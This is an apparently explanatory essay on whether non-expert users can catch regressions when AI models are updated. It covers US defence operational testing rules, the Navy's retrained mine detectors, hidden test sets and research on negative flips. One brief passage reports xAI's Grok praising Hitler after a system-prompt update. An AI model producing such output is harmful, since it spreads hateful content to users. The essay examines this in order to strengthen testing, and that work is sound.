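# Can acceptance testing by non-experts catch regressions in updated AI models?

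## Why updated models now need checking where they are used

An acceptance test is a check, done by or for the organisation receiving a product, that is used to decide whether the product may go into use. Hospitals run acceptance tests on new scanners, navies on new ships, and offices on new payroll software. The buyer decides beforehand what the product has to do, tries it out, and then accepts it, accepts it with limits or sends it back. Acceptance testing is harder for AI models. Developers may retrain and replace a model within weeks or days, often while people are relying on it. The people who receive the new version are mostly its ordinary users, such as sailors, soldiers, clinicians and office staff. Few of them know how the model works, and they may have a day or two to decide whether it is still safe to rely on.

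Defence has the most developed methods for this kind of decision, and it has long separated developmental testing from operational testing. Developmental testing is done during development, by or with the developer, to find out whether a system meets its technical specification. In operational testing, an organisation independent of the developer has typical users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. A radio can meet its range specification on the bench, for example, and still be useless to a soldier in thick gloves. According to a table in the National Research Council's *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010), the office that manages the programme chooses the conditions for developmental testing, which are "generally benign, laboratory", and the developer's personnel take part, while an independent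 agent runs operational testing with typical users.

Operational testing is independent because the office that buys a weapon usually wants it to pass. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, legislators created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test director's office) after reports that conflicts of interest had led to inadequate tests and to new systems that performed poorly in the field. In a later report, GAO describes the purpose of operational testing as evaluating a system in realistic combat conditions before full-rate production or full deployment. That timing suits a ship or a missile, which changes little afterwards, but it poorly suits a system whose central component may change the following week.

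An acceptance test of an updated model uses the same kinds of users and conditions as operational testing, but usually with far less time and often without an independent organisation to run it. Its main purpose is to find regressions, which are things the old version did acceptably and the updated version does worse.

### Patched software and retrained models

When a programmer patches ordinary software, a standard tool lists the lines of code that changed. Testers can use that list to find the functions that contain those lines and the functions that call them, then rerun the tests that use any of these functions. This method can miss problems, because a small edit can disrupt a distant part of a program through data the two parts share. But the list gives testers a starting point and some grounds for not retesting the rest.

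A retrained model comes with no such list. A neural network computes its output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by, its weights, come from training. In retraining, the developer runs new examples through the network and shifts the weights a little at a time so that the errors on those examples shrink. The trouble is that the same weights also take part in nearly everything else the network computes. Write f(x, w) for the score that a detector with weights w gives to an image x, and suppose that retraining changes each weight wᵢ by a small amount dᵢ. The score for x then changes by roughly

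Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ) · dᵢ

which is each weight's change, multiplied by how sensitive this image's score is to that weight, added up over all the weights. Training pushes the sum in a useful direction for the images in the training set. For any other image nothing holds it at zero. Developers usually mix old examples in with the new ones to keep the old behaviour in place, and this helps on average, but it guarantees nothing about a particular image. A tester could compare the two files of weights, and would find perhaps millions of slightly different numbers and no hint of which images the difference matters for.

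Small changes in a detector's score can matter because the detector turns that score into a yes or a no. Suppose it reports an object whenever the score passes 0.5. The developer then retrains it on pictures of rocky seabed. On sand, a large cylinder that used to score 0.95 now scores 0.91, and the operator sees no difference. A half-buried cylinder that used to score 0.53 now scores 0.49, and it disappears from the screen. The update may well have improved average performance, but it has also produced a negative flip, a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. This happened on sand, where the developer wasn't trying to change the model's behavior.

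Even an update that leaves the weights unchanged can spread in this way. Chatbots work under a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler, and an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the episode to an updated system prompt. A list of the changed lines existed, but those lines were sentences, and the only dependable way to learn how a model will act on a new sentence is to run it.

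So test results for the old version do not apply to the new one. The developer should rerun its own tests. But developers often retrain a model because conditions in the field no longer match their data, and it is the users who see the new conditions.

### Mine detectors that change within a week

The clearest case is the US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). The Navy searches for mines with underwater drones. A machine-learning model separates likely explosives from fish traps and other clutter in the drones' sonar images, which sailors then review. The models need frequent retraining because seabeds differ. Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major who led the project, told Bloomberg in 2024 that identifying an object on sand is a different problem from identifying it on rock or among debris. *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*,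 a Navy SBIR call for research proposals from small companies, describes the Navy's current detectors as built for uniform seabeds with little marine life, and as performing worse in coastal waters.

Deploying an updated model used to take six months, and Ksiazek said it now takes less than a week. This is partly because the Navy can now send a model to a drone when it surfaces instead of lifting it out of the water. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a 97 percent reduction at an exercise in the fall of 2023. That would cut six months to about five and a half days, which agrees with Ksiazek's figure. But the two figures are not independent, because both come from the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, and the unit was promoting its own project.

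The Navy's spending suggests that it believes them. The unit's first contracts with five software firms had a ceiling of $7.5 million. One of the five, Domino Data Lab, then won a $16.5 million award, which Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* describes as extending the work beyond mines. In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million. Reuters reported it in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Stone, 2026), while the Navy was clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

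All these figures measure how fast a new model reaches the drone, not whether it works better than the old one. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, a catalogue entry for another of the five firms, lists validation among the things the software should speed up. Domino's software, by Stone's account, lets the Navy monitor its detectors in the field, identify failures and push corrections. Such monitoring works best on errors that somebody sees. If a detector marks a rock as a mine, a sailor looks at the picture and rejects it, but if it misses a mine and no sailor examines that stretch of seabed, the log won't show the error. To count misses, testers need to know the correct answer for each case (the ground truth) independently of the model and before the drone goes to work.

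### Retraining by the operators themselves

In June 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit gave two companies, Vizgard and Syzygy Integration, a contract to demonstrate counter-drone models that retrain on the device in the field. According to the trade publication Unmanned Systems Technology, an operator who sees the model make a mistake would flag it in the map application that troops already carry, and could deploy a retrained model within hours. The usual route of sending data back to analysts takes weeks.

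The companies have undertaken to show that a model can be retrained "within hours", but no official source confirms that they have done so. *The bigger picture*, published by the British government's UK Defence Innovation, makes a more modest claim: Vizgard's retraining software shortens improvement in the field from weeks to days, "even for non-technical users". Either speed leaves little time for an outside tester. The plan includes tools for operators to verify the retrained model themselves, so the person who reported a fault may also decide whether the fix is safe. The natural check is to see whether the reported mistake has gone, but that check is the least likely to find a regression, because the retraining targeted that mistake and any new ones will be elsewhere.

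### The 30-day target

Office staff encounter this problem when they use chatbots. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy directs the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with model vendors so that the department can deploy each new model "within 30 days of public release". It also makes deployment at this speed a primary criterion for future model purchases.

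Hegseth requires vendors to make it possible to deploy a new model within 30 days, but this requirement sets no date by which an office has to switch. Commentators tend to shorten it to a duty to adopt every new model within a month. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) read it that way in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, and argue that such a mandate defeats itself because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has had time to map its failures. Still, Hegseth clearly prefers speed. He writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", and he includes test and evaluation in a list of areas where "blockers" must be removed.

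The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, does not order deployment within a month, although Kane and Chaudhry also believe that it does. Trump asks in it for frontier models "without delay" and for rigorous testing, with standard methods due for review within 120 days. He also requires agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which personnel depend without the government's knowledge and approval. An official who approves a modification needs some reason to think it harmless, and for a retrained model that reason has to come from a test.

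Deployment has been slower than the target. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial chatbots, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. On 9 February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the deployment of ChatGPT, but personnel did not get either product until 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. These were first installations, and a vendor already on the portal can presumably replace one model with another much faster.

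The two products' Impact Level 5 clearance concerns the safe handling of sensitive unclassified data. It does not cover whether a new version still summarises a logistics plan correctly. Users are best placed to notice if it does not, and Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the portal had almost 1.7 million users by July.

Kane and Chaudhry contrast these chatbots, which change constantly, with the narrow systems the Pentagon has fielded for years, which "do one task and stay fixed". But Project AMMO's mine detector does one task and may change every week. Their wider point, that a single test before deployment is no longer enough, therefore applies to more systems than they allow.

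Official advisers had already been moving towards testing systems in use. The Defense Science Board (2024) called for testing to continue into training and operations. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon and the services write iterative testing and steady input from end users into their policies. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. Independent oversight shrank over the same period. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) counts 265 programmes on the test director's oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later.

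### Which non-experts

People who are not experts in AI can lack different knowledge and skills. A sonar operator, ward nurse or claims clerk knows the task, can often tell that an answer is wrong, and knows which conditions make the work hard, but has never trained a model or planned an experiment. An office worker who asks a chatbot about a branch of contract law he has never dealt with knows neither the task nor the model. He can judge whether the answer reads well, but hardly whether it is true. A professional tester from a proving ground can plan trials and count failures, but may never have worked on a system that learns from data.

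From here on, a non-expert tester is a person who knows the task but has no training in machine learning or test design, such as the sonar operator, the nurse or the clerk. Military units and hospitals have many such people, and they are available when an update arrives.

### A retrained sonar detector

In a hypothetical case, a naval unit uses a sonar detector that finds 90% of test objects planted on the seabed. The developer retrains the detector and sends the unit a new version. Six sonar operators have two days to decide whether to accept it.

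The operators have 200 recorded passes, each a stretch of sonar recording over one planted object. The crew that planted the objects logged what each one was and where it lay, so the operators have ground truth for every pass. They can play the same recordings through the old and new versions. The old version is still available, so they can go back to it if they decide to, which is called rollback.

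The passes differ in four ways that the operators expect to matter. In test design, each of these conditions is called a factor, and its settings are called levels.

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed | sand, mud, rock, debris | 4 |
| Object type | cylinder, sphere, wedge | 3 |
| Range | near, middle, far | 3 |
| Sea state | calm, rough | 2 |

That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, from a nearby cylinder on sand in a calm sea to a distant wedge among debris in a rough sea. The operators do not know whether the new version still finds 90% of the objects overall. They also do not know whether it has become much worse in a few combinations while staying the same in the rest.

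## Who designs the test, who runs it and who judges it

The six sonar operators would choose the passes, run both versions, count the misses and decide whether to accept the update themselves. In US operational testing, several organisations share that work, and federal law bars some people from parts of it.

The programme office buys the system and pays for the tests. An operational test agency plans each test, runs it and analyses the results; the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have one. Ordinary crews operate the system during the test. For major programmes, the test director's office approves the plan beforehand, may send observers, and reports to Congress afterwards. The programme office, which hopes the system will pass, still has some say in the test conditions. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets out the general procedure, the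 programme manager and a joint working group derive the test scenarios from military plans and task lists.

The test agencies became independent in 1971, when the deputy secretary of defense told the services to give operational tests to field commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. Before then, according to the National Academies, the agencies were often subordinate to the organisations developing the weapons, and hardly any test results went directly to decision-makers. Independence from users matters because a unit that decides whether to accept its own updates may be swayed by its preferences. A crew may forgive a new sonar's faults if it has waited years for it, and be less forgiving if it likes the old one.

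### The rules in federal law

Congress defined operational testing in section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". Both requirements guard against tests that make a system look better than it is. Calm weather and familiar targets make the task easier than it will be in war, and a hand-picked crew or the manufacturer's own engineers can make up for a system's faults without noticing, because they already know which readings to ignore.

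Section 4171 of the U.S. Code limits the role of people who stand to gain from the result of a military system's test. For a major programme, the contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs that the military plans to give them in combat. The exception keeps the test realistic, because leaving out company technicians would be misleading if they will maintain the system at the front. The law is stricter about judging the results. A contractor that helped to develop the system may not be involved "(in any way)" in setting the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation. Otherwise, the company could define failure in a way that let its own product pass, even if it took no part in running the test.

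Modelling and simulation alone do not satisfy the requirement either. A simulation contains only the conditions that its programmers thought of, and field tests exist largely to find the others. The operators' 200 recorded passes fall between a simulation and a field test, because the sea and the objects were real but the operator replays the passes at a desk with nothing at stake.

Other provisions protect the test director. The director may give views to the Secretary without anyone's approval and is independent of the officials responsible for buying weapons. Nobody may assign the director developmental testing, beyond giving advice, because the director would then be judging systems that he or she had helped to fix. The director's report on a major programme goes to Congress with the same content that the Secretary received, and the Secretary may add comments but may not edit it.

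Directors can refuse to approve a test plan, and no operational test of a major programme may start without their written approval. The programme also has to wait for the director's report before it moves beyond low-rate initial production, the small first run from the factory. But directors cannot stop a weapon. The law requires only that Congress has received the report, so the department can go ahead even if the report is damning.

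The law's main condition also applies at that production decision. Sending a retrained detector to a drone is not a production decision, so an update can reach sailors without triggering section 4171.

### Operating a system and testing it

Ordinary soldiers and sailors take part in defence operational tests, but as operators. Professionals choose the conditions, using a method called design of experiments, decide what to record and what counts as a failure, and analyse the results. Defence is therefore no ready-made precedent for letting users check their own AI models. The Department of Defense's instruction also requires the test agencies to have written criteria for deciding which earlier data they may reuse, and to check whether later changes to hardware or software, which include every retraining of a model, have undermined those data.

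The professionals also test the users. The Pentagon's manual for AI systems instructs test agencies to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. If a sailor trusts a detector that has missed a mine, the testers record a joint failure of the sailor and the detector, without relying on the sailor to report it.

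| Job | Major weapon programme | The six operators' test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing conditions and number of trials | Operational test agency, with the test director's approval | The operators |
| Operating the system | Typical users | The operators |
| Recording and scoring | Operational test agency | The operators, using the planting crew's log |
| Judging whether the system works | Operational test agency and test director | The operators |
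| Deciding whether to use it | Senior defence officials | The operators |

The precedent of operational testing gives good reason to have typical users operate the system during a test. But it provides almost no evidence about whether they can do the other jobs in the table, because professionals have been doing those. Sonar operators may turn out to be good at some of them, but showing this would require evidence from outside operational testing.

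### The manual for AI systems

The test director's office issued the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and much of it concerns data, which it divides into four kinds:

- Developers use the *training set* to fit the model.
- They use the *validation set*, drawn from the same population, to see how well the model is learning and to adjust its settings.
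- Developers and testers share the *test set*, which measures the capabilities and limits of the finished model.
- Testers keep the *independent test set* from the developers, and it has no case in common with the other three.

The sonar example shows why the independent set has to stay hidden. The old detector misses the object in about 20 of the 200 passes. Suppose the unit sends those 20 recordings to the developer, with the answers, and the developer adds them to the training set. The next version may well find all 200 objects, which would raise the score from about 90% to 100%, but it may be no better on any other stretch of seabed.

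Hiding the recordings doesn't fully solve this if the developer still learns the scores. The developer could submit ten versions, each of which really finds 90% of objects, and keep the one that does best on the 200 passes. If the versions made unrelated errors, the winner would score about 93% on average by luck. Versions of the same model share many errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but a unit that receives weekly updates will go through ten versions in ten weeks.

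The department wants the independent set to represent operational conditions, include examples unlike the training data, allow for faulty inputs, and grow over time. The programme manager and the test organisations together appoint a "trusted agent", who helps to build and maintain the test data. The test organisations withhold the data in coordination with that agent. The programme manager therefore helps choose one of the parties controlling access to the data, which seems tolerable as long as the test organisations also control access.

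The phrase "no common instance" is a bigger weakness. A drone may pass the same cylinder twice in ten minutes. The two recordings show nearly the same picture but count as separate instances, so one could go to the developer and the other into the hidden set without breaking the rule. A careful keeper would hold back every pass over any object in the hidden set, and preferably whole stretches of seabed.

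The department requires test organisations to state in their plans when, how and how often developers train the model, including during the test itself. They must also identify the testing, regression and validation that follow training, track the versions of the data and the model, and automate regression testing as far as possible. The programme manager sets the criteria that will trigger further operational testing once the system is in use.

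All of this suits retrained models. The manual also notes that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so even a repeat of last month's retraining needs its own check. But it sets no minimum number of cases and no limit on how much worse a new version may be. A plan to rerun twenty cases after each retraining would meet the wording of the clause on regression, unless a reviewer objected. The working group that helps to plan the tests must include experts in AI or autonomy, one of whom would presumably object, but the six operators have no such colleague.

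The manual's other large limit is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, as a mine detector does from labelled sonar images. It does not apply to generative AI, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for those techniques mature.

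The Department of War has not updated its manual for operational testing of AI, so the manual still excludes the chatbots on GenAI.mil. In July 2026, the department's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual's original date and no change number. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, records a February 2025 guidebook for developmental testing of AI systems, but that testing happens at an earlier stage.

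### A smaller test office

The manual relies on somebody having time to review test plans. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test director's office to cut staff and any function the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the department in deploying the best systems quickly. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

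The office had 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, and the order left 30. Military Times (2026), citing GAO's audit, reported that the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. Although the oversight list shrank over the same period, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. This ratio is crude because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military staff.

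GAO interviewed the office's action officers, who assess individual weapons and who said they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Hegseth had also ended contractor support, and stopping one contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The action officers thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their views, and GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Some programmes also left the oversight list for harmless reasons, such as cancellation or the completion of testing.

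The office's limited oversight of fast-track programmes is harder to explain. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a route for prototyping and fielding equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route, according to Military Times, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Action officers feared that the services would use the route to avoid operational testing. GAO made no formal recommendation, but asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of such programmes. Equipment that has to change quickly is likely to take this route, so frequently retrained models would probably be found in these programmes.

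The current law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, includes amendments Congress made in December 2025. The Secretary must now request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, and the director may bring in staff from federally funded research centres. But the director must also make sure that operational testing "supports" the objectives of the acquisition system. The older guarantee of independence from acquisition officials remains, and it isn't obvious how a director should reconcile it with the new duty when a test is about to delay a purchase.

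Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth to object. The law still requires the director to send Congress an unclassified annual report.

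The department is short of AI staff too. The Chief Digital and AI Office oversees what the Pentagon calls responsible AI, and has a division for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, recommends that the office address its workforce needs in this area. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of 10 authorised oversight posts had been filled as of February. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. A unit that receives an updated model should probably not expect a specialist from Washington to check it.

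### Speed and independence

Hegseth has argued for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would rather buy some things that disappoint than leave troops with outdated equipment. The argument is strong for retrained models. Suppose that on a rocky seabed the old detector misses three mines in ten and the new one misses one. During each week of testing, crews using the old detector miss two mines in ten that the new one would have found. Even the old office, with its 126 posts, could not have reviewed weekly updates to every detector in the fleet. Amy Henninger, in written answers to the Senate on her nomination as test director, said the systems now under test "evolve rapidly, even after fielding".

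The case for independent testing rests mostly on history. POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, says Congress created the test director's office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly in tests. Congress added live-fire testing in 1986, after unrealistic trials of how well the Bradley fighting vehicle would survive an attack. These were new weapons that people had spent years on and tied their careers to. A developer who has spent four days retraining a detector has less to lose from a bad result, and so presumably feels less pressure to hide one. These cases also don't establish how much independence a small update needs.

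But fast deployment helps only if the update is better, and somebody has to check that. If the new detector is worse on sand, fast deployment spreads the fault to every drone within a week. Independent testing also need not take long at this scale. Planting objects, logging them and agreeing a plan may take weeks, but a unit can do all of that before the update exists. Replaying 200 recordings through two versions might then take an afternoon. Independent testing of a new ship is slow because the testers have to take it to sea, a delay that replaying recordings avoids.

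### Independence in a unit of six

A small unit cannot set up its own test agency, but it can decide who keeps the hidden cases, who may see them, and who can refuse an update.

The keeper should have no part in retraining the model and no particular wish to see it pass. The crew that planted the objects is a natural choice because it already has the log. An operational test agency would be better, because it could keep separate sets for many units and replace them as repeated use makes them less useful. Outside defence, the US standards agency NIST announced a similar service in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) says the service will grade models in selected areas on data that NIST provides solely for that purpose.

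Deciding who may see the cases is harder, because the developer needs to know what went wrong. The unit can start by describing the failure, for example that the new version misses half-buried cylinders on sand at long range. If that isn't enough, it can hand over some of the recordings, but it then has to retire them from the hidden set and plant new objects to replace them. This takes boat time, but if the unit never does it, the test will measure very little after a few months.

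Some ways of delivering a model make it hard to keep test cases secret. When office staff test a chatbot that runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor receives every hidden question, and only the contract can prevent the vendor from keeping it. When operators retrain the counter-drone models in the field, the operator who flags mistakes also supplies the training data, and anything stored on that device might end up in the next round of training. The hidden cases would have to stay on another machine, with a colleague who doesn't flag mistakes.

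Finally, someone has to be able to reject the update, and an operator whose next promotion depends on the officer who asked for it is badly placed to do so. The test director reports directly to the Secretary and writes a report that nobody may edit. A unit can copy both arrangements on a small scale. The operators write down their finding before they discuss it with the developer, and send it unaltered to the commander and to one person outside the unit. The commander can overrule them, much as the department can proceed over a test director's objections, but has to sign the decision. If nobody has signed within the two days, the old version should normally stay in use, so that nobody can get the update through just by waiting.

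## Deciding beforehand what counts as a regression

Suppose the six sonar operators replay all 200 passes, and the old version finds 180 objects while the new one finds 184. An officer who wants the update can correctly say that detection rose from 90% to 92%, while an operator who opposes it can also correctly say that the new version misses eight objects the old one found. If nobody agreed beforehand which figure matters, whoever has the higher rank will probably decide.

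### What an average hides

The operators can see both figures at once if they sort the passes by what each version did.

| | New version finds it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| Old version misses it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

The new version has eight negative flips and 12 positive flips, where it finds an object that the old version missed. The average depends only on the difference between the two counts, so it rises by (12 − 8) / 200, or 2 percentage points. It would rise by the same amount with 16 negative flips and 20 positive flips, although the new version would then miss twice as many objects that the old version found.

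Researchers report negative flips as a rate, and they use two different denominators:

- As a share of all cases, the rate here is 8 / 200 = 4%.
- As a share of the cases that the old version got right, it is 8 / 180 = 4.4%.

The two figures are close because the old detector was usually right. They differ more when the old model was weak. If a chatbot used to answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly and an update breaks 60 of those, the rate is 6% of all questions but 20% of those it used to answer correctly. The share of all cases makes it easy to calculate the change in accuracy, by subtracting it from the matching rate of positive flips. The share of previously correct cases is more useful to users because it measures how much of what used to work has stopped working. A vendor who quotes a "negative flip rate" may mean either, so a receiver should ask for the counts.

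### How much updates break

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate, measured as a share of all cases, for models that label images. They compared two copies of one network that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Each copy labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but the two differed on 10.4% of them. Because the copies were equally accurate, half of those differences were negative flips, or 5.2% of all images. Swapping one copy for the other would therefore leave average accuracy unchanged, but the new copy would mislabel about one in 15 of the images the old one got right. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one still produced 3% negative flips.

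Language models behave similarly. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues replaced one version of the language model BERT with a larger one. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but the larger model got 2.82% of cases wrong that the smaller one had got right. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), up to three in ten of a new model's errors were on cases that the old model had handled correctly.

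Retraining on additional data, which is what the Navy does with its mine detectors, also causes negative flips. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found them in text classifiers whose overall accuracy had improved. They point out that users notice at once when a familiar request fails, but notice a better average only over time. They also found a partial remedy, which is to blend the weights of the two versions:

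blended weight = α · (old weight) + (1 − α) · (new weight)

With a suitable α between 0 and 1, the blend had as few as a third of the negative flips and kept the gain in accuracy. Yan and colleagues had cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% by penalising the new model for departing from the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. Developers can therefore reduce negative flips if a receiver sets a limit on them.

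*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports more recent figures for six updates of language models that anyone can download. The table gives the results for five of them on two tests, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). It leaves out the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which Sheng and Lu treated separately because the new model was so much stronger. "Lost" means negative flips out of the questions that the old model got right.

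| Update | MMLU-Pro accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro lost | GSM8K accuracy (points) | GSM8K lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 (28.3%) | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27.4%) | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) |
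| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) | +35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |

An update's overall gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how many previously solved problems it now fails. On GSM8K, the Mistral update gained more accuracy than either Qwen update but also failed a far larger share of the problems its old version had solved. On a set of harder mathematics problems, its accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but it failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old version had solved.

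The MMLU-Pro figures probably overstate the harm. The old models answered without written reasoning and got only about 28% to 42% of the questions right, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Missing those questions after an update doesn't show a loss of ability. Guessing rarely works on GSM8K, so its range of 2.6% to 23.6% is more informative. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may lose less.

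Sheng and Lu collected one answer per question and turned off the models' randomness. Chatbots in ordinary use usually have some randomness, and may answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday with no update in between. To avoid mistaking chance for regression, an office testing a chatbot would have to ask both versions each question several times and define success as, say, nine right answers out of ten.

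A receiving unit would save a lot of work if it could spot the flips without knowing the correct answers. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how far its output probabilities had moved from the old version's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. Changes in probability helped more often on hard mathematics and on writing code, but no signal was best for every update. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model was already known to have answered correctly, confidence ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random preserved success 82% to 85% of the time. On the full set of questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. So the unit has no substitute for running both versions on cases with known correct answers.

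### Flips inside a larger system

Many office chatbots search a collection of documents and write an answer from the passages they find. An update may replace only the search component. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a keyword search method, with each of three neural search models in turn. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall, but missed them for some questions where BM25 had found them. On 3,452 questions about Wikipedia, for instance, one model found relevant passages for 1,422 questions where BM25 had not, while the reverse happened for 63.

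They then checked whether lost passages led to wrong answers. They had a small language model use the retrieved passages to answer questions from HotpotQA, which need facts from more than one page. The three search models had lost passages for 143, 156 and 125 questions. The answer went from right to wrong in 24, 33 and 19 of these, or about 15% to 21%.

The language model had already answered most of the remaining questions wrongly from the old passages, so few correct answers could be lost. Where it had been right before, its answer became wrong in 76 of 79 cases. This was one small model on one set of questions, but an office whose chatbot usually answers correctly should expect lost passages to matter much more than the 15% to 21% suggests.

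The definition of success also changed the results a great deal. Irankhah and Arif first counted a search as successful if it found any relevant passage, and about 2% of BM25's successes on HotpotQA became failures. When they required every relevant passage, the figure was 12% to 17%. The stricter definition suits a clerk who needs both halves of a contract clause. Where possible, though, scoring the final answer is simpler, since the clerk will rely on it.

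### What users have learned to expect

People who work with a model learn where they can trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens to that knowledge after an update. Participants in an online game judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI. They could accept the advice or work out the answer themselves at some cost, and they lost more by accepting bad advice than they earned by accepting good advice. The AI made its mistakes on a recognisable kind of object, so participants could learn when to ignore it.

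Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. Some players got an update that made errors where they already expected them. For others, the new version made mistakes on objects the old one had judged correctly. These players and the AI did worse together than before, even though the AI had improved.

A sonar example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 objects lie on sand and 20 on rock. The old detector finds all of those on sand and half of those on rock, or 90% overall. The operator knows this, so she trusts it on sand and searches the rock recordings herself. If she finds everything on rock, together they find all 100 objects. The new detector finds 95% on both kinds of seabed. If she keeps her habit, they find 76 on sand and 20 on rock, so the team's total falls from 100 to 96 even though the detector itself has improved from 90% to 95%.

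With the better detector, she could spend less time reviewing rock and more reviewing sand, but only if she knows that the pattern has changed, and a missed mine gives her no signal. Players in a game see their score after each round, so they can relearn faster than she can. The game may therefore understate the problem for mine hunting. However, its players had no colleagues to warn them and no briefing on the new version, and a naval unit can provide both.

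Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility by the share of the old version's successes that it keeps. For the 200 passes, that share is 172 / 180, or 95.6%, which is 100% minus the second form of the negative flip rate. They found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks, and proposed penalising new errors during retraining. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method to individual users, because an update that suits one person's experience may conflict with another's; for example, an improvement on rock won't reassure a crew that has worked only over sand.

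### What the receiver writes down

The operators can put their criteria on a single page, and should date it before the new version arrives.

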